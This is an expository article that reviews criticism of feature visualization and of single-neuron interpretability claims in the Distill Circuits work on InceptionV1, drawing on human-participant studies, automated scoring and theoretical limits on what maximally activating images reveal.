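# Criticism of feature visualization and neuron-level claims in the Distill Circuits work

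## What the Circuits authors claimed and what evidence they gave

The Circuits thread is a series of articles that began in March 2020 in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. In it, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, and collaborators set out to explain an image-recognition network one neuron at a time. Much of their evidence consists of feature visualizations, which are synthetic images generated to make a chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Critics have since challenged both the images and the conclusions about single neurons that the group used them to support. Distill had presented the thread as "early stage exploratory research" and invited critical commentary from experts in adjacent fields.

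### The network and its units

Most of the work concerns InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 categories, such as Siberian husky. It has 22 layers, each of which does one round of arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. Most are convolutional layers, in which small filters slide across the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and turns any negative total into zero. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The layer mixed3b, where the Circuits authors did their most careful work, has 480 channels on a grid of 28 by 28.

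A unit is one such channel, or one neuron of the last layer; the Circuits authors usually write "neuron" for both. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 units. Training adjusted their weights until the network classified photographs well, so researchers have to find out afterwards what any one unit responds to.

The obvious method comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat, recorded from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired for edges at a certain orientation. Researchers can similarly run a large collection of real photographs through a network and rank them by how strongly they activate one unit. The photographs at the top are that unit's dataset examples. Those further down the ranking show what activates the unit moderately or barely.

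The photographs that most strongly activate a unit have drawbacks too, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe three in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. A unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The top nine photographs, a common number to inspect, may show only one of several things that activate the unit. And the most informative image may not be in the collection. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that where strong activations are rare, the photographs that pass a cutoff tend to bunch just above it, so a small change in the cutoff can replace many of them. They support this with a mathematical argument and a small simulation.

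### From noise to picture

Feature visualization generates an image from random noise instead of using photographs. The computer calculates the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which is how much the activation would change if each pixel value rose slightly. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the process. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran 2,560 of these steps per image in *Feature Visualization*, the article that laid the groundwork for the Circuits pictures.

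On its own this doesn't work. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a computer optimized for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier. The classifier duly labels it a bell pepper, and a human sees only fine-grained static. So researchers add regularization, some pressure that keeps the image closer to what people can read. In its simplest form it is a penalty, and the finished image is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

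Here *a(x)* is the unit's activation for the image *x*, and *R(x)* is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural by some chosen measure. Each step then pulls in two directions:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The first gradient raises the activation and the second lowers the penalty. The step sizes, ε₁ and ε₂, set the weight of each gradient.

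The choice of *R* strongly affects the resulting image. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels removes static, but it also discourages sharp edges, which the unit may respond to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead randomly shifted, scaled and rotated the image a little before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes would survive. They also used a mathematical representation of the image that makes fine static slower to form. Others search only among images that a second, generative network can produce. Those results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details came from the network under study and which from the generator.

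With mild regularization, an image optimized for bell peppers often contains scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. Nguyen and colleagues raise two possible explanations. The network may never have learned the overall shape of a pepper, or changing an image pixel by pixel may just make it easier to add another shiny green patch than to form a whole pepper. The image alone isn't enough to tell which is right. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, concluded more generally that regularization is already an act of interpretation, which takes place before anyone looks at the result. Newer methods still compromise, but in different ways. *VITAL* (2025), for instance, describes a technique that aligns the statistics of the synthetic image with those of real ones.

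### What the 2017 article promised

The main reason Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gave for using optimization instead of relying on photographs is that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to accompany the cause. Suppose the photographs that activate a unit most strongly are mostly of clocks. The unit could be responding to clocks or to curved edges. If an image optimized from noise to activate the unit ends up as a bare curve, that is a good reason to favour curved edges.

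Optimization had already produced at least one surprise. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images for the category "dumbbell", and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The network had apparently learned the arm as part of the object. Photographs would hardly have revealed this if every one showed somebody lifting the dumbbell. A researcher can also use optimization to generate an image that excites two units at once, which a fixed collection of photographs may not contain.

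"Feature Visualization" (2017) acknowledges that optimized images can mislead and gives an example. Unit 143 of the layer mixed4a is better described as detecting fur texture, but its plain optimized image shows eyes and downward-curving edges, from which a reader might reasonably conclude that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the authors generated several images at once and rewarded them for differing from each other, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. The dataset examples broadly supported the fur description, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. But the article also warns that rewarding variety can itself introduce irrelevant details, including eyes.

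*Feature Visualization* describes unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, which responds to cats, foxes and cars. It says that units like this one suggest that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Its conclusion adds that feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. Two of the later criticisms, that a single image can leave out much of what a unit responds to and that a single unit can respond to unrelated things, had therefore appeared in *Distill* before the Circuits thread began.

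### Three speculative claims

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the thread with three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. A feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and is often a single neuron. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that researchers can also rigorously study and understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

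The authors called all three claims speculative. They modelled them on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which was badly wrong, and argued that a strong claim is worth stating even if it may prove false.

The first claim is about directions, so a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things, doesn't refute it. The features may still lie along combinations of neurons. Olah and colleagues acknowledged such neurons as a major challenge and proposed that networks spread features over shared neurons to save space, which they called superposition. They also wrote that, after thousands of hours of study, they believed neurons, "or in some cases, other directions", are typically understandable. Most of the criticism is about this claim, which is much closer to the level of the single neuron. The essay supports it with their experience and a few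 worked examples, but doesn't count how many neurons they had understood and how many they had not.

They offered less evidence for universality and acknowledged that it was "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and one other family of low-level units in four well-known networks, and a couple of low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They had not yet done the comparative work needed to show that the same features, rather than merely correlated ones, form in each network. They thought the circuits programme could continue without universality, though researchers might then have to start afresh with each important network.

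### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The main example is a family of units in the layer mixed3b that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues chose curves as an intermediate case between edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and features like ears and faces, which many researchers doubt they detect. They gave seven arguments that these units detect curves.

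| Argument | What the authors reported | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualization | Optimized images for these units reliably contain curves | Feature visualization |
| 2. Dataset examples | The photographs with the strongest activations contain curves at the expected orientation; moderate activations go with poorer or tilted curves | Photographs |
| 3. Synthetic examples | The units respond to artificial curves near their own orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | Artificial images |
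| 4. Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit's activation fades and the unit for the next orientation takes over | Rotated photographs |
| 5. Feature implementation | The weights leading into the units form a readable procedure for detecting curves | Weights |
| 6. Feature use | Later units that draw on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved things | Weights |
| 7. Handwritten circuits | Weights that the authors set by hand, following the same procedure, largely reproduce the units' behaviour | Weights |

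Only the first argument depends on feature visualization. The reasoning is that whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation. Strictly, this holds only without regularization, when the image is unreadable. Regularization partly shapes any image that a person can interpret. This is not much of a problem for curves, because the same regularization applies to every unit in the family and so can hardly explain why neighbouring units' images curve in different directions.

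The arguments from weights depend on the pictures more than they appear to. The Circuits authors themselves say that weights become meaningful once one understands the features they connect. To read a weight as "a line detector excites a curve detector", somebody must already have labelled both units, and pictures are one way to do that. The seventh argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it ends in a test whose outcome doesn't depend on the labels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues ran that test in *Curve Circuits* (2021) and found that their handmade units approximated the original units' responses to synthetic curves over a range of radii and orientations.

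An earlier article, *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, distinguishes three things that "detects" may mean: that curves themselves, and not something correlated with them, cause the unit's response; that the unit responds to many kinds of curves; or that it responds to nothing else of importance. The optimized images are mainly evidence about the first, causation. They show a unit's behaviour at its extreme, and the article points out that the unit could behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activation. It says there is "no substitute" for looking at a unit's responses to dataset images to learn what the unit does in practice.

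### From curves to dog heads

The authors expected to spend a week on that family of ten units but spent months. At that pace, nobody would get through 10,000 units, so the evidence for most of them has to be thinner. One example in *Zoom In* is a unit that the authors believe detects dog heads at any angle. Their evidence is an optimized image, whose geometry they admit is impossible, and a set of dataset examples consistent with it. They write that this combination is "already quite a strong argument" because the optimized image establishes a causal link, while the dataset examples test the unit in practice and would reveal a second kind of stimulus. *Curve Detectors* likewise calls the two "collectively strong evidence" of what a neuron does.

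The case for the dog-head unit seems too quick. The seven arguments about curves are convincing largely because they differ so much from one another, and the dog-head case starts with only two of them. The authors say people are most sceptical about high-level units like this one, so they are accepting less evidence where there is more doubt. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly are also a weak test for a second stimulus if that stimulus produces only moderate activations.

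Besides the two kinds of picture, Olah and colleagues suggested testing the unit on a 3D model of a dog's head, and they traced a circuit in which separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other before later units combine them. They planned to test this account in a future article by editing the weights. None of the nine articles that Distill lists is about the dog-head circuit.

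### The choice of standard

Olah and colleagues thought that researchers studying neural networks' inner workings had not agreed on how to judge claims of this kind. Some wanted benchmarks that score a method, and others wanted user studies that measure whether people benefit from it. Olah and colleagues preferred to treat the work as natural science, in which researchers investigate a network as they would an organism and make falsifiable claims about it. Small circuits suit this approach because anyone who understands one should be able to predict what will happen when they change its weights. Olah's group acknowledged that such claims cover very little of what the network does.

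The standard is reasonable, and the work on curves largely meets it. But the authors overstate the contrast with user studies. They saw the usual evaluations as testing whether a method is useful rather than whether its findings are true. Yet "this picture shows what the unit responds to" is a factual claim that can be tested. If it is true, someone who has seen the picture should be able to predict which new images will excite the unit.

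Borowski (2020) tested that consequence in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* and reported that synthetic images help people less than dataset examples do. Feature visualizations can also mislead, which is the concern of *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). Another criticism is about selection, because a reader who sees a curve detector and a dog-head detector cannot tell how typical they are. A broader complaint, which borrows the thread's own vocabulary, is about rigour. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) blames misleading results in work on single neurons on the "seductive allure of visualization" and on too little measurement and user research. Finally, a unit like the one that responds to cats, foxes and cars has no single meaning for even a perfectly reliable picture to show.

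## Tests with human participants

Borowski and six colleagues were the first to measure how well people can predict the activations of units in a network's middle layers. They used InceptionV1 and made their synthetic images with Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's 2017 method and code. They included real photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised when the photographs did better than the synthetic images.

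### Choosing between two photographs

In each trial, the participant sees two query photographs in the middle of a screen. One activates the unit strongly, and the other is among the photographs that activate it least. Nine reference images that strongly activate the unit appear on one side, and nine that activate it very weakly appear on the other. All 18 references are synthetic in one condition and photographs in another. If the strong references are full of fur and the weak ones are not, the participant will probably pick the query with the furry animal. Guessing would be right half the time. The participant clicks a number from 1 to 3 to give both the choice and a level of confidence, and the screen then shows the right answer.

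The researchers deliberately made the task easy. Out of 50,000 photographs, the strong query ranked in the top 110 for its unit and the weak one in the bottom 20. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much the references help than to a typical value.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew this type of network judged 45 units. They were right in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors), and were close to chance without references. With photographs, they gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster and were highly confident in them much more often. The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied the number of references. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues later repeated the first experiment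 online with 260 crowdworkers and a subset of its units.

| Test | Participants | References | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski, first experiment | 10 | Nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Borowski, second experiment | 23 | One strong | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Borowski, second experiment | 23 | Nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
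| Zimmermann and colleagues, online repeat | 260 | Nine strong, nine weak | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Participants scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images in every test. The score for synthetic images was 82% in the often-quoted result but 65% in another test, though the tests used different units and participants. Even 65% is well above chance, so the synthetic images do carry some information about the units.

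Photographs were not better for every unit. For one unit in the layer mixed4d, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and nine did with photographs. For a unit in mixed5b, the result was reversed. With ten answers per unit these counts are noisy, but they give some support to the practice in the Circuits work of looking at both kinds of image.

A defender of feature visualization might argue that reading these images takes training. The second experiment compared ten experts with 13 laypeople and found no significant difference (p = 0.44). But "expert" meant somebody familiar with such networks, and not all of the experts had used feature visualization. We can't infer from the experiment how someone would do after the thousands of hours that Olah and colleagues reported spending.

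### Hand-picked units and natural queries

The first experiment also tested the charge of cherry-picking. Nine of its 45 units were hand-picked for being easy to interpret, most of them from a selection that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had published. Participants did slightly better on these than on random units, but the difference was not significant with either synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59). When Borowski and colleagues combined the two kinds of image in one analysis, they found a significant effect of hand-picking (p = 0.035), which they judged small.

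Each participant saw only nine hand-picked units per condition, so one answer moved that person's score by 11 percentage points. Ten people are enough to reveal a large and consistent difference, such as the one between photographs and synthetic images, but not to rule out a difference of a few points. The photographs also left little room for improvement, since people were already right about 92% of the time. So the comparison weakens the charge that the published units are wildly unrepresentative, but doesn't show that they are typical. Selection can't explain why photographs did better than synthetic images, because they did better on the hand-picked units too.

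One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the queries were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images. They added that supporters of feature visualization see its independence from natural images as a strength, supposedly because this shows more precisely what the unit is sensitive to. If so, the synthetic images should have helped with natural queries too.

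This reply is good if the aim is to predict which photographs excite a unit, but less convincing if the aim is to find out why. If a unit's top photographs all show a bird on a branch, a participant who picks the query with a bird on a branch will be right whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Participants can therefore do well on the test by knowing what accompanies a strong activation, whereas optimization was supposed to isolate what causes it.

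### Predicting the effect of an occlusion

Zimmermann and colleagues designed their main experiment in response to comments of this kind on the earlier study. The experiment concerns the difference between two claims. The first is that everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation, regularization aside. The second is that people who look at the image learn enough about what causes the activation to predict how changing a photograph will affect it. The first could be true and the second false, because an optimized image might contain fur, eyes and curved edges, all of which raise the activation, and a viewer might still not know which of them matters most in an ordinary photograph.

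The experiment tests the second claim. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a plain square 90 pixels wide, which is 40% of the image's width. They compared all possible positions of the square and kept the versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants had to pick the version that activates the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, the right answer is presumably the version in which the head is still visible.

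Each participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no references at all.

The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two experts, who were the study's first authors. The main analysis included 50 crowdworkers per condition who had passed the attention checks, and each judged 18 units from nine layers of InceptionV1.

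Crowdworkers shown synthetic images as references chose correctly in 67 ± 4% of trials according to the results section, or 68% according to the abstract. They scored between 66% and 67% with the three other kinds of reference, and 60 ± 3% with no references. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. The two experts scored just 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers.

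Participants can score 60% without references because the photograph itself contains clues. Always choosing the version in which the main object is less covered would score 63%, as would always choosing the version whose covered patch has less pixel variation. Neither rule uses any information about the unit. Participants who saw nine synthetic images therefore scored about seven points higher than those who saw no references, and about four points higher than either rule.

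The condition with both kinds of image matters most for the Circuits work, because *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors* treat that pairing as strong evidence. Showing both helped participants no more than showing either kind alone. A Circuits researcher can spend days on a unit and look at many more images, whereas these crowdworkers typically spent less than ten seconds on a trial. Still, the result counts against the idea that the combination quickly makes the cause obvious.

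The study has limits, some of which are acknowledged in the paper. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover an ear or a curved edge. The study tested only eighteen of the network's thousands of units, and performance varied a lot between them. People tended to do worse on trials where the two squares made little difference to the activation. No group of participants already knew what the units respond to, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall from 100% comes from the references and how much from the task. This doesn't affect the comparison between kinds of reference, since everybody faced the same task.

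Photographs and synthetic images were level in this experiment, although photographs had led by 19 points in the online version of the earlier test. One plausible explanation is that photographs are very good for recognising similar photographs but not especially good for finding the part that matters. Synthetic images should in theory avoid that weakness, but people who saw them did no better. These results don't refute the claim about the optimization process. However, the Circuits work uses the images as evidence for labels such as "dog head detector", and such labels depend on a person reading the image correctly.

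### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and newer networks might have units that are easier to understand. Larger networks, for instance, have more units, so each unit might respond to fewer things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the original two-photograph task. They compared nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, trained on up to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks.

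With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all nine networks. No network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were somewhat harder. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did for every network. The synthetic images may have helped less because researchers had developed the method for making them mainly on InceptionV1, although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each network. Synthetic images helped more for a network trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to its input, as earlier work had predicted, but still less than photographs did.

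A follow-up in the same study raises a more serious concern about labeling units from their strongest activations. For two of the networks, both versions of ResNet-50, the researchers replaced the most extreme query photographs with slightly less extreme ones. The strong query now came from the 99th percentile of activations, so it still activated the unit more than almost all ImageNet images did. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance. *Curve Detectors* had warned that a unit might behave differently at ordinary levels of activation, but here accuracy fell at activations still far above those levels.

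The researchers considered whether the harder task was unfair, since the less extreme photographs might excite the unit for a different reason. They argued against this because the distribution of activations is a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at the high end. But two kinds of stimulus can produce overlapping ranges of activation, so the smooth hump doesn't settle the question. If a unit does respond to something else at the 99th percentile, its label is incomplete anyway. No one has yet run the test on InceptionV1, where the synthetic images might work better.

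### Scoring units without people

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 in this way would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people, to compare each query with the references. Write *s(q, E)* for the average similarity between a query *q* and a set of references *E*. With a plus sign for strongly activating images and a minus sign for weakly activating ones, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

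$$p = \sigma\Bigl(\alpha\bigl[\,s(q^{+},E^{+}) - s(q^{+},E^{-}) - s(q^{-},E^{+}) + s(q^{-},E^{-})\,\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant that the researchers set using 5% of the units with human scores. The probability is high when the strong query looks more like the strong references and the weak query looks more like the weak ones. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average probability over 20 such choices.

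The score correlates with human accuracy at 0.80 for single units, where noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. To test whether the score could predict accuracy on units that people had not judged before, the researchers picked the 42 such units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50, and showed them to 236 new participants. The participants did better on the high-scoring units than on the low-scoring ones.

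For InceptionV1, the average score was 0.99 for the easiest group and 0.63 for the hardest. Units therefore differ enough for selection to matter a great deal, even if the nine hand-picked units in the earlier comparison with random units weren't far above average.

Zimmermann and colleagues then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest. Networks that classify images more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. InceptionV1 was therefore an unusually favourable network for the Circuits work, which makes it riskier to extend that work's conclusions about single neurons to other networks.

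The program predicts how well people will do on the test just by comparing how images look, without any information about the unit. This doesn't prove that people solve the task in the same way, but it suggests that a high score mostly means that the photographs that activate a unit most strongly look alike. That is a weaker result than knowing what causes the activation.

### Newer visualizations and newer tests

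Since 2021, researchers have developed methods that make more natural-looking images. One of them, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves, fixes the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs, and optimizes only how the waves line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO on the occlusion task with 174 participants and three networks. The test's four conditions included the 2017 method and a control with no visualization. Both the kind of visualization and the network significantly affected the odds of a correct answer. But the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a named category, while the disputed claims are mostly about units in the middle of a network, which have no agreed names.

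*VITAL* also reports a study with human participants and concludes that its images are easier to understand than those of earlier methods, including MACO. The study compares only methods of generating images, so it doesn't show that the new images are easier to understand than photographs. For a unit in a middle layer, the method also copies statistics from patches of the photographs that activate that unit most. Agreement between a *VITAL* image and the dataset examples is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between those examples and an image optimized from noise without them.

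Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared how easily people interpret single neurons and directions, the weighted combinations of neurons that the first Circuits claim describes. They collected 16,835 responses from 481 people in three experiments on two networks, using photographs as references. People consistently found it easier to recognise the common pattern for directions than for neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. This supports the cautious wording of the Circuits claim and counts against reading it as a claim about neurons. The automated score had shown no systematic benefit from a related way of finding directions, though that analysis was only exploratory.

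In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit prefers. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32, apparently because they could still rule out the query that resembled the weakly activating references. The baseline therefore differs between networks. The 2023 study had put the ResNet-50 slightly ahead, at 83% to 80%, but the order reverses when the scores are measured from these baselines.

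Participants may have used weak references to eliminate a query, but this casts more doubt on the rankings of networks than on the criticism of feature visualization. Half of the conditions in Borowski's second experiment had no weak references, and photographs still helped participants more than feature visualizations did.

Instead of having people choose between two photographs, Colin and colleagues asked them either to click on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond or to describe the feature in their own words. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about directions in six recent networks. For each direction, participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps that marked the important regions, so the results don't show how much the synthetic image contributed. The most useful finding for the older debate is that participants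 were most confident in their descriptions for a network called DINOv2, even though those descriptions agreed with one another less than for any other network and people were also worst at locating its features.

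## Tests of the method inside the network, and proofs of its limits

If a participant misjudges a unit, the picture may have been bad or the participant may have misread a good one. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by working without human participants in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024). The paper compares how a network processes synthetic images and photographs, then proves how little anyone can infer about a unit from the images that activate it most and least.

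The paper calls a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. The accompanying formula instead describes the converse, in which two units share a visualization but behave differently. The first fault means that the visualization shows something irrelevant to that behaviour. The second means that it leaves something out, as any short summary of a complicated unit must, including a page of photographs.

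The researchers altered trained networks so that the visualizations changed drastically while the networks' behaviour on photographs hardly changed. Nobody suspects that InceptionV1 was altered this way for the Circuits work, so the paper's results on an unaltered network are more relevant here.

### Following an image through the layers

If the visualization of the "cat" output shows what makes the network recognise cats, the earlier layers should respond to it roughly as they do to photographs of cats, because paws and fur should activate many of the same units in both. The paper's sanity check is based on this idea. The researchers tested units in the output layer because each one stands for a known category.

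They picked ten of InceptionV1's 1,000 categories at random and generated ten visualizations of each with the 2017 method. For a pair of images, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between all the activations in a layer. It is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They did this for 138 layers and sub-layers, using a sample of the possible pairs. The full comparison across all 1,000 categories would have taken about 1,800 years.

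Any two photographs have something in common, so a raw correlation is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore rescaled it:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here ρ_vis is the average correlation between a category's photographs and its visualizations. The other two terms are the average correlations between photographs from the same category and between photographs from different categories. The score is 1 when the visualizations resemble the category's photographs as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when the visualizations resemble them no more than photographs from other categories do.

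The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, the activations for a cat photograph were about as similar to those for a pizza photograph as to those for a cat visualization. The score rose in the last third, as expected, because the optimization aims to activate the output unit, and this requires suitable activations in the layers just before it. Two other measures of similarity gave the same results.

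The paper concludes that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images."

### Does the conclusion follow?

The researchers acknowledge that a visualization can reasonably differ from a photograph in its edges and textures. They object that the mismatch continues into layers where, according to the Circuits work itself, units respond to parts of objects. That is a serious problem, but some aspects of their check may exaggerate it.

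The score may depend on where features appear in the image. The largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels on a 112 by 112 grid), so the check compares activations location by location. A visualization with dogs' heads scattered all over it might activate the right channels in the wrong places and get a low score. Photographs probably suffer less from this, because people tend to put the subject near the middle. Averaging each channel over its grid before comparing the images would show how much position matters.

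Synthetic images also have unusual colours and textures. The researchers trained a small classifier that could tell them from photographs with more than 99% accuracy. Perhaps any odd-looking image, even a careful drawing of a cat, would do badly on the check.

A reviewer asked whether unfamiliarity alone could explain the result, so the researchers added an appendix analysis using two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet but is harder for standard classifiers, while NINCO contains only things outside those categories. The researchers recalculated both ends of the scale from each collection and placed the original visualization results on the new scales. Except in the last few layers, NINCO photographs of the same thing resembled one another far more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. If unfamiliarity were to blame, the NINCO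 photographs should no longer have resembled one another much.

This control tests unfamiliar subjects but not unfamiliar pixel patterns, because both collections consist of photographs. It also compares NINCO photographs with one another, whereas the original check compares a synthetic image with a photograph. A better control would compare drawings of cats with photographs of cats. The researchers conclude only that distribution shift either plays no role or is much larger for visualizations than for NINCO.

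The check is also in tension with the original purpose of optimization, which was to isolate causes. An image of a bare curve will differ from photographs of clocks even if the curve is exactly what the unit responds to. An image can also pass the check and still mislead people about the unit. *Don't trust your eyes* gives the example of a unit that responds to grass but whose visualization shows realistic cows standing on grass. The researchers therefore treat passing as necessary for trust but not sufficient.

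Even so, the units that detect the cause should respond to both kinds of image, which should raise the score well above 0 before the last third of the network. The result is therefore evidence against using an output unit's visualization to infer how earlier layers recognise the category.

The paper's result is much weaker evidence about the units that the Circuits work mostly studied. A curve detector in mixed3b has far fewer layers before it than an output unit does, and the researchers did not test such units. Units like these have no official category, but the photographs that activate each unit most could be used instead. The paper suggests that its result may explain why people in user studies do better with photographs than with synthetic images, but this is a guess, because the participants judged units in the middle of the network. The evidence covers ten output units in one network,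 visualized with one method, and the paper's conclusion is much broader.

### What a maximum reveals

The mathematical part of the paper applies to any method that searches for the images with the most extreme activations, however well it does so. It treats a unit as a function *f* that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualization then gives the user four things:

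$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

The user sees the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activations, and applies some rule *D* to predict the activation for every other image. The rule can be anything, including an expert's judgement. Its error is the largest gap between the predicted and true activations for any image.

Proposition 1 concerns a very lazy rule, which is to guess the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum every time. This can never be wrong by more than half the range:

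$$\sup_x \left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\min}+f_{\max}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

The lazy rule makes no use of either image. By Theorem 1, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every function *f*, there is a function *f′* with the same four reported values for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range:

$$\sup_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

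Theorem 2 extends the result to an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. No rule can guarantee the right answer for every image.

A simple case shows why. Let the "image" be a single number between 0 and 1, and take two functions:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le 0.5\\ 2x-1 & x>0.5\end{cases}\qquad h(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x\le 0.5\\ 1 & x>0.5\end{cases}$$

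The function *g* stays at 0 until *x* = 0.5 and then climbs to 1, while *h* climbs to 1 by *x* = 0.5 and stays there. For both, the user learns that the minimum is 0, at *x* = 0, and the maximum is 1, at *x* = 1. But at *x* = 0.5, *g* is 0 and *h* is 1. A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.5 for both functions, and any other guess is off by more for one of them.

The example relies on ties. Every point from 0 to 0.5 is a minimum of *g*, and every point from 0.5 to 1 is a maximum of *h*, so the reported extremes match only if the method happens to return the two ends. A user who saw several of the tied points could tell the functions apart. But slight slopes in place of the flat stretches easily remove the ties. Suppose *g* rises slowly to 0.01 at *x* = 0.5 and then climbs to 1, while *h* climbs to 0.99 at *x* = 0.5 and then rises slowly to 1. Each function now has a single minimum and a single maximum,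 and any guess of the value at *x* = 0.5 is still wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

Extra knowledge about the function can help. For example, knowing that its slope never exceeds 1 would rule out both *g* and *h*, leaving only the straight line from 0 to 1. The paper works through several such assumptions.

| What the user knows about the function | Error that no rule can guarantee to beat | Can the user always tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
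|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | Half the range | No |
| It consists of straight pieces, or it only ever rises or only ever falls | Half the range | No |
| It is convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl | A quarter of the range | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | Half the range, unless the limit is low | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | Half the range in some cases | No |
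| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | None, because the user can recover it exactly | Yes |

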